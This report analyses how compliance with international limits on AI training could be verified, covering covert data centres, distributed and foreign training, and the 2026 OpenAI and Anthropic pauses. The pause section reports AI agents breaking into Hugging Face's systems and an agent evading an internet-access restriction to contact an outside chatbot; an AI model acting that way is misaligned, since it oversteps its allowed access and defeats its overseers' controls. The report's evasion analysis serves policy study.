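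Estimates of capacity are less exact. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and estimated its capacity at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. A monitor with an estimate that wide could miss a large expansion inside a declared building.

The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite pictures are poorly suited to tracking a site's operation, because little changes outside once the building is finished. Some visible clues can still show that machines are running, but nothing more. At Horinger, Epoch AI saw coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which appear when the fans move between exposures, and inferred that the buildings were running. It also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

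Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, and can take them from the side as well as from above, but a state can close its airspace to them. The pictures also show only a building's exterior, so they help little if nothing outside looks unusual.

### Power records, signals and ground sensors

Utility records could reveal a customer that draws a large, steady load day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A load of 10 MW stands out to the utility but doesn't identify the customer as an AI developer, and a load of 0.1 MW is hard to pick out among millions of others.

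*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is even more doubtful about power records. It estimates that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and considers it likely that a state could hide a cluster of that size. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after 18 months a violator with new chips would need about half the power for the same amount of computation.

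A violator can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Even if a site uses the grid, a foreign government would have no right to see the utility's records unless the agreement gave it one.

Signals intelligence means intercepting communications. Training produces a lot of distinctive traffic as chips exchange updates to the model, but in a single data centre that traffic stays inside the building. Traffic in and out of the building is occasional and looks ordinary, such as downloads of data and software. A violator can eliminate even that by disconnecting the training network from the internet.

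Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibrations from compressors and fans. They are one of the few physical tools that could detect an underground site. But someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site, not for searching a whole country. The site's operator can also dampen the vibrations.

### Supplier records and people who talk

Very few companies make the parts of an AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan dominates advanced packaging, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A government with access to their records could estimate how many chips exist and who bought them. Building permits, company accounts and shipping documents provide further evidence. These records usually identify the owner of the chips but not the building that houses them.

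Owners can also falsify records. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British think tank, reports that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used fake documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Prosecutors also say that the company buying the servers lacked the capacity to store or use them. A monitor could look for that kind of mismatch in purchase records, but only a visit careful enough to tell real equipment from dummies would settle it.

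Smugglers need customers, which makes them easier to find than a secret state project would be. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under export control. The sellers' stock claims implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Reporters for The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and were in direct contact with 25. Selling these chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI points out, so the sellers have little reason to keep quiet. A government assembling its own cluster could avoid the open market.

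Human sources may be the best way to detect a covert project, because people who work on it know what the chips are for. Baker and colleagues write that it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, and that this depends on how many accomplices the violator has and how loyal they are. How well interviews work depends on whether the accomplices can lie without getting caught. National intelligence agencies may be able to work without the other side's cooperation, but their findings are hard for outsiders to verify.

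Other things being equal, each additional person who knows about a covert project makes exposure more likely. Suppose each has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of exposing it, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 20 people it is about 18%. In reality the chances are not independent, because a state can lower them all together by watching everyone involved and threatening their families. The calculation still shows why a small, trusted team is such an advantage, and why a project that also needs builders, electricians and chip suppliers is at greater risk.

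### The case of underwater data centres

Researchers have examined seabed data centres more closely than most other unusual ways to hide chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a state that wants to run 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. It assumes a power supply of 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods of about 2 MW each, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

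Nobody has built anything close to this. Microsoft's Project Natick, which formally ended in 2024, kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, drawing 240 kilowatts. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial pods off Hainan. Its newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

Power and cooling are manageable. Undersea cables already carry far more than 200 MW, and seawater removes heat well. Natick's servers also failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable servers on land, partly because the pod was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to jostle the equipment.

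Repairs are the serious obstacle, because a large training run needs thousands of connections between chips, and technicians constantly have to clean or replug them by hand. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead of repairing broken ones, but Teague and colleagues expect large costs and delays. They conclude that the project makes sense only if concealment matters more than efficiency.

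**Thermal detection.** The pods would warm the water, and the warming at the surface depends on how fast the current carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise in water temperature from a dense 200 MW cluster to 0.3 °C, assuming the cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through 10 metres of water. That is within the natural variation of surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster. In very calm water, such as a lake, the rise could be 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a violator would avoid such places. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and discharges at the surface.

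Acoustic detection is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that sensors could detect the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Most of that range falls within a state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. The US Navy's long-range listening network relies on a sound channel in deep water, so it would help little with pods in 35 metres of water. Even a sensor close enough to detect the hum might not identify its source, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds. A single offshore wind turbine can be louder than the estimated noise of the entire cluster. To confirm the source, someone would probably have to send an underwater drone with sonar, which an alert host could detect.

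Cameras and radar can detect the ships involved, but not the pods themselves. About 60 vessels worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables this cluster would need. Building the pods takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Monitors could watch shipyards and look for cable ships that switch off their tracking signals. Later, repair ships returning to the same empty patch of sea would attract attention. But if the state finished laying the cables before the agreement began, monitors would have to rely mainly on detecting those repair visits.

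The estimates are rough, particularly for sound, which could be off by 15 decibels either way, but the conclusion doesn't depend on much precision. Hiding chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building would be easier than hiding them under water, because technicians could walk in and supplies could arrive by lorry. The underwater case is worrying mostly because these easier options exist and have been studied less.

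### Combining weak methods

No single outside method is reliable, but several together can be much better. If three methods each have a 30% chance of finding a site and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 66%

Combining three detection methods helps less when the same sites tend to evade all of them than when the methods fail independently. Suppose that half of all undeclared sites are hidden so well that none of the methods works, and that each method independently has a 60% chance of finding any other site. Each method then has a 30% chance overall, but together they find only 47% of sites. If all three always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is 30%.

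Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite pictures and power records as independent, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. That is reasonable for an ordinary data centre, but less so for a violator who moves chips into an old aluminium smelter. Heavy cooling and a large power bill would both be normal there, so the choice of building defeats both methods. A worker's tip-off depends less on the building, so human sources probably add more to satellite pictures than power records do. But adding methods can also add false alarms, which affect how the parties respond.

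### Whether detection comes in time

To stop a training run, a monitor has to find the site before the run ends, and building a data centre usually takes longer than training a model. According to Epoch AI, land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023 and the first building opened 20 months later, in June 2025. That building held about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months or 10²⁴ in less than two days.

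If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of discovering a site, they have an 88% chance of discovering it during 20 months of construction, a 41% chance during a five-month training run, and a 10% chance during a one-month run. A violator that finishes the building before the agreement begins therefore avoids most of the risk. For the same reason, an agreement would benefit from a list of existing sites that each side had compiled before anyone had much reason to hide them.

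A violator cannot assume that a slower run at a smaller site is safer, because a longer run leaves more time for discovery. By the run-size formula, about 5,300 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP over 18 months. They would need roughly 5 MW, below the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. But if the chance of discovery were even 2% a month, it would add up to about 30% over the whole run, three times the risk of the one-month run at the larger site. These monthly rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them, and they would vary with the site and the staff.

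Outsiders also need time to turn clues into a finding. The alleged Supermicro scheme began in 2024, and the arrest came in March 2026. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to the buyer and the public charges. An intelligence agency might act sooner than prosecutors, who need evidence that is strong enough for court. Even so, the case suggests outsiders could have good reason to be suspicious long before they could prove anything to another government.

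### Why some countries are easier to watch

A lot of information about American data centres is public. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite picture marking two of the substations for xAI's site and their power capacities. Photographs from a flight that someone commissioned in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company had permits for 15. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. These details came out without spy satellites or official inspections. American employees can also talk to journalists, with more legal protection than their Chinese counterparts have.

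Outsiders can see less of what happens in China, but public records still reveal some of it. Epoch AI used a local government announcement to date part of the Horinger construction, and C4ADS found the university purchases in Chinese government records. But the Chinese government can remove such records if it decides they matter. It can also monitor staff and punish their families, and foreign reporters have far less freedom to investigate there. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the global count of data centres probably misses some in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without rules that make sellers identify their customers, and expresses hope that the government has a better secret estimate.

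An agreement that relied on outside evidence would therefore expose violations more readily in the United States than in China. This would give American negotiators reason to object to relying on such evidence and Chinese negotiators reason to keep doing so.

The United States has more people who could report a secret cluster than China does, but it also has far more chips among which to hide one. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be about 0.7% of the American stock but 5% of the Chinese one.

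## Prohibited training in declared, scattered or foreign facilities

A party can also break a training limit without hiding a large building. It can train in a data centre the other parties already know about, divide the run among many small sites, or have the work done abroad.

### Training where the owner reports inference

An agreement that limits training but permits inference leaves most of the world's AI chips running. As MIRI's *Summary* points out, most chips that can run a model can also train one, so when an owner claims to be doing only inference, the other parties must either trust the claim or check it.

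The largest sites are very large compared with the proposed thresholds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the largest at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By the run-size formula, a tenth of such a site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. The owner would not have to buy or build anything, and the main cost would be lost income from customers those chips would otherwise serve.

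Training and inference do differ inside the building. During inference, the model turns an input into an output and its weights stay the same. A training step also produces an output, but the chips then calculate a change to each weight and apply it. In a large run, many copies of the model learn from different parts of the data and have to combine their changes after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of changes at 16 bits per weight comes to 200 gigabytes. Copies that answer different customers never need to combine anything, and a long text answer is only a few kilobytes.

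*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a check based on how chips are connected. Large-scale training links thousands of chips through fast connections, but efficient inference needs only dozens or a few hundred. An owner could therefore group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow links could carry text but would be too slow for the weight changes of a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without reading any code, and the equipment already exists. However, slow links might also obstruct permitted services that handle images or video, newer training methods need less communication between chips, and inspectors would need access to the building.

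Reinforcement learning makes training harder to tell apart from inference. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers use the same software for it as for serving customers, although the workload pattern is not quite the same. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that this stage can take 70% of the computing resources when attempts run to 16,000 tokens (pieces of text). *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70–80% of total training time for typical tasks. The share is lower when the attempts are short.

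These percentages overstate how much of the arithmetic is inference. Epoch AI explains that chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Calculating the weight changes also takes about twice as many operations as the pass through the model that precedes it. Text generation may therefore take most of the chip time but account for only about a third of the FLOP. However, someone watching a data centre would see the chip time rather than the FLOP.

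The chips that write attempts can also use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so their links to the chips that adjust the weights can be slower. In Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run INTELLECT-2, the machines writing attempts used four times as much computation as the machines doing the training. The owner of a site that divided work this way could report that its chips were running inference, which would be true of most of them.

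Pre-training still looks quite different from inference, so the problem is worst for limits on later training stages, such as the 10²³ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for any rules.

An outsider who sees only a data centre's building and power supply cannot tell whether it is training a model or serving customers. Epoch AI notes that an owner may use the same site to experiment, train or serve customers. Total power use shows roughly how busy the chips are, but either workload can keep them busy, and the traffic that would distinguish the two stays inside the building.

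Measurements taken much closer to the chip contain more information. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe on one chip's power supply to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, but the method needs physical access and they tested it on only one chip model. Nobody has yet shown that early tools for checking declared inference are strict enough to rely on. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of twenty mechanisms for governing inference, identifies verification as the main constraint in all four governance scenarios it considers.

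Outsiders could confirm a complete shutdown far more easily. Chips that draw no power are not training anything, so a foreign government could look for heat from the site and watch its power lines and backup generators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such checks feasible within a year, but treats a shutdown as a measure for emergencies or transitions because it would also stop every permitted service at the site. Governments without inspectors must therefore choose between stopping useful work and accepting a rule they can't check.

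A breach at a declared site leaves mostly human and commercial traces. Engineers know what they are running, and some may talk. The owner might also turn customers away while reporting plenty of inference capacity. That would be a reason to ask questions, but companies also keep chips free for research and peaks in demand.

### Spreading a run over many sites

A threshold that applies to each site separately is easy to evade, because a developer can split one training run across distant sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger run, spread across 23 American sites with a combined power of 10,000 MW. Connecting them with about 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical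 fibre would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the network would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The parties would therefore have to add up the training computation at all of a developer's sites, including sites that look harmless on their own.

Large sites with their own fibre are still visible from orbit. Small sites connected through the ordinary internet would be much harder to see, but their connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years if the sites combined their changes to the model after every step. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before the copies are combined. This reduces communication by a factor of up to 500, with only a small loss of quality in the original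 experiments. Compressing the changes reduces communication further. The main penalty comes from using many sites, because their copies drift apart and averaging them wastes some of the work.

MIRI's draft treaty requires registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Its definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that work together, so the draft already forbids scattered runs. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that a ban may not be enforceable. If monitors found one small, unregistered group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

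A MIRI researcher estimated the danger by building a simulator that extrapolates results from published experiments to larger runs. MIRI then added a second registration threshold at 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below the original threshold could hold a larger model than the drafters had expected. According to MIRI, the memory threshold nearly doubles a violator's cost and requires five times as many sites. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians, and could not guarantee that every technician would keep quiet.

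That post, from April, summarised a then-unpublished MIRI report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the full version, came out in May and gives less dramatic figures. The cap raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%, though the violator still needs about five times as many sites. The table shows the cheapest arrangements without the cap, assuming at most 16 H100-equivalents per site, 100-megabit connections and about two years of training.

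| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficient single-site run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column already allows for the waste from averaging. For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's draft counts operations performed, so the run would count as a larger breach than one would infer from the resulting model.

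None of the arrangements in the table needs anywhere near tens of thousands of sites. With the memory cap, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 170. The cap has no effect on the cheapest plans for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because both already use groups of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. Even with the cap, two rooms of chips would be enough for a run at the strictest proposed threshold, and few people would need to know about them.

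Scattering becomes very wasteful at higher thresholds. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 140 times as many sites and 120 times as much money, but yields a model worth only about three times as much computation. The 4,706 sites would contain about 75,000 H100s, whereas by the run-size formula, about 4,000 H100s in one building could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same two years. That building would need about 4 MW, too little for satellites to find it reliably. Before good verification exists, a violator able to hide one medium-sized building would have little reason to use thousands of small ones. Scattering would become more attractive if monitors got better at finding such buildings.

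Using more sites also raises the risk of exposure. If each site had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of being discovered during the run, independently of the others, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 3% with 34 sites and about 99% with 4,706. But a discovery wouldn't necessarily end the run. Rahman notes that inspectors might fail to prove that a site belonged to a network, and that some newer methods let training continue when sites drop out. He therefore recommends inspecting all the suspected sites together.

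Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private violators. He rates no countermeasure above medium against states, and rates whistleblower programmes low. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, because the training needs no more bandwidth than an ordinary household connection provides. Limiting everyone's bandwidth would hurt the public far more than a state. Chip purchases are easier to notice, since buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips would attract attention in a market economy. Barnett suggests lowering the size below which clusters escape monitoring, which would make monitoring more intrusive for everyone else.

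#### How far the evidence goes

Nobody has yet trained a model this way at the scales that matter most. The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the strictest proposed threshold. The simulator relies mainly on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, each with at most 16 billion weights, but its largest simulated runs involve up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the finding that scattered runs can cross the thresholds robust, but he is much less sure of the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes that the violator has enough good training data. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web.

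Epoch AI independently reached a similar view in December 2025. It found training over the internet technically feasible at the scale of leading models, although the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much computation. In the experiments it reviewed, going from one site to eight wasted about a third of the computation. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a violator would need six times as much computation as at a single site. For 625 sites, the trend gives a multiple of about 3.5 and Rahman's simulator gives 6.6, so his estimate is more cautious.

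Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, internet runs would match the largest runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that open projects relying on spare machines from volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to sustain that growth. A state that already owned the chips wouldn't have that problem.

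Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter than pre-training because generating attempts at tasks requires little communication between sites. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines. A violator could start from an existing public model and have many small sites generate attempts for one site that adjusts the weights. Most of those sites would do only inference, which makes it even harder to define what a monitor would have to find.

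### Foreign clouds, partner companies and states outside the agreement

A party could also have a model trained on someone else's chips. It could rent the chips from a foreign cloud company, pay a partner company to do the training, or move its researchers to a country that has not joined the agreement.

Countries other than the United States and China have enough capacity for a prohibited run. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 10%, which would leave about 18%, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, elsewhere. One per cent of that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.4 million. A trained model the size of DeepSeek V3, stored at 8 bits per weight, would then take the violator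 about an hour and a half to download over a one-gigabit connection.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer divides a run equally among four cloud companies, each of which performs 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over the limit, but each company sees a job less than a third of the limit. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. Newer training methods make it more practical because the four parts need to communicate less often.

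To find the total, the cloud companies would have to share records and work out that their four customers were working on one model, even if the customers had different names and addresses. Kryś and colleagues think the amount of data passing between the parts, and the internet addresses involved, might reveal the arrangement, but that this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. They also judge that rules requiring providers to identify their customers are developing too slowly. Cloud companies compete and promise their customers confidentiality, so they are unlikely to share such records without a legal duty. If the companies are in different countries, several governments would have to impose that duty.

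A partner might also split a run into consecutive stages, training a model to just below the threshold and then passing it to a second company abroad to continue. An agreement that counts all the training a model has ever received would cover this, but the count would depend on records held by two companies in two countries.

Even if the parties correctly totalled the computation used in a run, they would need to agree on who was responsible for it. A company based in a member state might have a foreign subsidiary that rents chips in a third country, outside the agreement, from a cloud provider based in a fourth. A rule that covers only training on members' territory would miss this run. A rule that covers chips owned by members' companies would miss it if the cloud provider was also from outside the agreement. A rule based on the customer would cover it, but only if investigators could trace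 the subsidiary to its parent.

The MIRI draft places duties on people and organisations as well as places. It bars members and their citizens from funding, hosting, supervising, equipping or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere. That closes much of the legal gap, but someone still has to discover who paid for the run and who directed it. The home government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it hadn't known about the run. Its rivals would then have to decide whether the state or a company was responsible for the breach.

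A training run by a country that never joined does not breach the agreement, but it can damage it in similar ways. MIRI worries that members will secretly place research in such countries, that a few key researchers will move there, and that members will abandon their own restraint if they fear being overtaken. It proposes denying non-members advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, it argues, nobody else could produce leading chips, and those already outside the agreement would gradually wear out. That argument is persuasive over several years, but much less so for an 18-month interim agreement, during which most of the chips non-members already own would still work. Members would also have to stop non-members from renting chips in members' territory, which requires checks on chip use that an interim agreement lacks.

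A training run abroad leaves more records than one at home, including contracts, invoices, bank transfers and perhaps records of staff travel. The foreign provider's employees are also harder for the violating state to watch or threaten than its own citizens. A provider based in a rival state would be particularly risky. But a host outside the agreement has no duty to report what it sees, and it earns money from the customer, so the evidence may stay in its files for a long time without being disclosed.

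## Company pauses in 2026 and what outsiders could confirm

The ways to breach a limit described so far are hypothetical, because no binding agreement exists. The closest real cases are the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the second half of 2026. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. No public evidence shows that either company broke its commitment, but outsiders had few ways to check.

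### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause applied to training that prepares models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later reported that the company had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Neither measure, as described, covered pre-training or serving customers with finished models. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) reported that the company's stated reasons were security and alignment (making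 a model behave as people intend).

The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Work on less capable models could continue.

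That wording leaves unclear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference or also to training. If it applies to both, OpenAI could have continued any training in which the model used no tools. Most of the press took the pause to cover all training of the latest models, and OpenAI later described it that way too. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November signed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, says the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at a "real competitive cost". A rival trying to check the pause in September would have had to guess which reading was right and which models counted as the most capable.

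OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that only OpenAI could judge. Satellites and power records would have done little to help outsiders confirm the pause, since neither can be used to tell training from inference.

### Anthropic's paused environments and delayed run

Anthropic announced a narrower pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks. Other training continued. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

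This was probably the hardest of the year's pauses to check from outside. An observer would need to know which simulated tasks a model was practising and agree with Anthropic about which were higher-risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

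Anthropic's second pause concerned pre-training. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for companies to slow down. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's two main reasons were better protection of the model's weights against theft and better alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. He will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. He still considers a full pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

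Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

Anthropic could use the chips meant for the delayed run to serve customers, do safety research or post-train existing models. If the run needed 100,000 H100-equivalents (an invented figure), those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished some pre-training runs and reached the normal gap before the next. A deliberate pause and a normal gap would look much the same to an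 outsider.

The best outside evidence for the delay is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The critical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" there on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. But outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when pre-training starts.

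Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research, and that the essay does not commit anyone to checking or publishing the records of who used the new model for what.

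In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more capable models. Earlier versions committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic changed a voluntary policy openly, so this was not a covert breach, but it shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made only to itself. Whether Anthropic would pause now also depends partly on its rivals' progress, which it can't observe directly.

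### What companies know about one another

OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies learn about one another mostly from informal sources.

Staff who change employers know about their old company's plans. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, UA.News reports, but he did not report a broken pause. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from sharing it.

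Leaks can provide more recent information. In October someone leaked all 37 pages of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, three days after Politico first reported on it. But that draft had circulated among congressional staff, whereas a company can keep its training schedule to itself. Another LessWrong commenter expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic's delay were a cover for racing ahead.

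That is plausible, but silence is only weak evidence that a pause is real. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a pause is fake, and that a fake would leak within six weeks 30% of the time (both figures are invented). If nothing leaks, the rival should still put the chance of a fake at about 15%:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

AI companies also share suppliers. A cloud provider or chip maker can see a customer's orders, and sometimes how heavily the customer uses the equipment, but customer confidentiality discourages suppliers from sharing this information. This is especially awkward for Google, which supplies computing to other AI developers while building competing models. If it passed on information about a customer's training, it could lose the customer and face a lawsuit.

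Outsiders can easily observe public releases but can infer little from them about current training. Anthropic released one new model on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Those releases are compatible with a delay, because the company would have trained the models earlier. A period without releases is equally hard to interpret. Amodei has said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds leading models, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

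OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity over time, which would give outsiders a more regular signal than releases do. If the figures improved sharply during a claimed pause, rivals would have reason to question the claim. However, OpenAI would choose when to measure and which models to include. Pachocki also acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, so outsiders couldn't easily compare figures across companies.

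Reputation gives a company a reason to keep its word even when nobody can check. A third LessWrong commenter argues that a fake pause would lose Anthropic a lot of trust for very little gain, unless superintelligence were only a few months away. If that is right, reputation deters cheating least when superintelligence is near, which is also when cheating matters most.

A company might also gain reputation just by announcing a pause. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the six-week delay, but they didn't treat it as a serious loss.

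### What embedded evaluators would add

In his first essay, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

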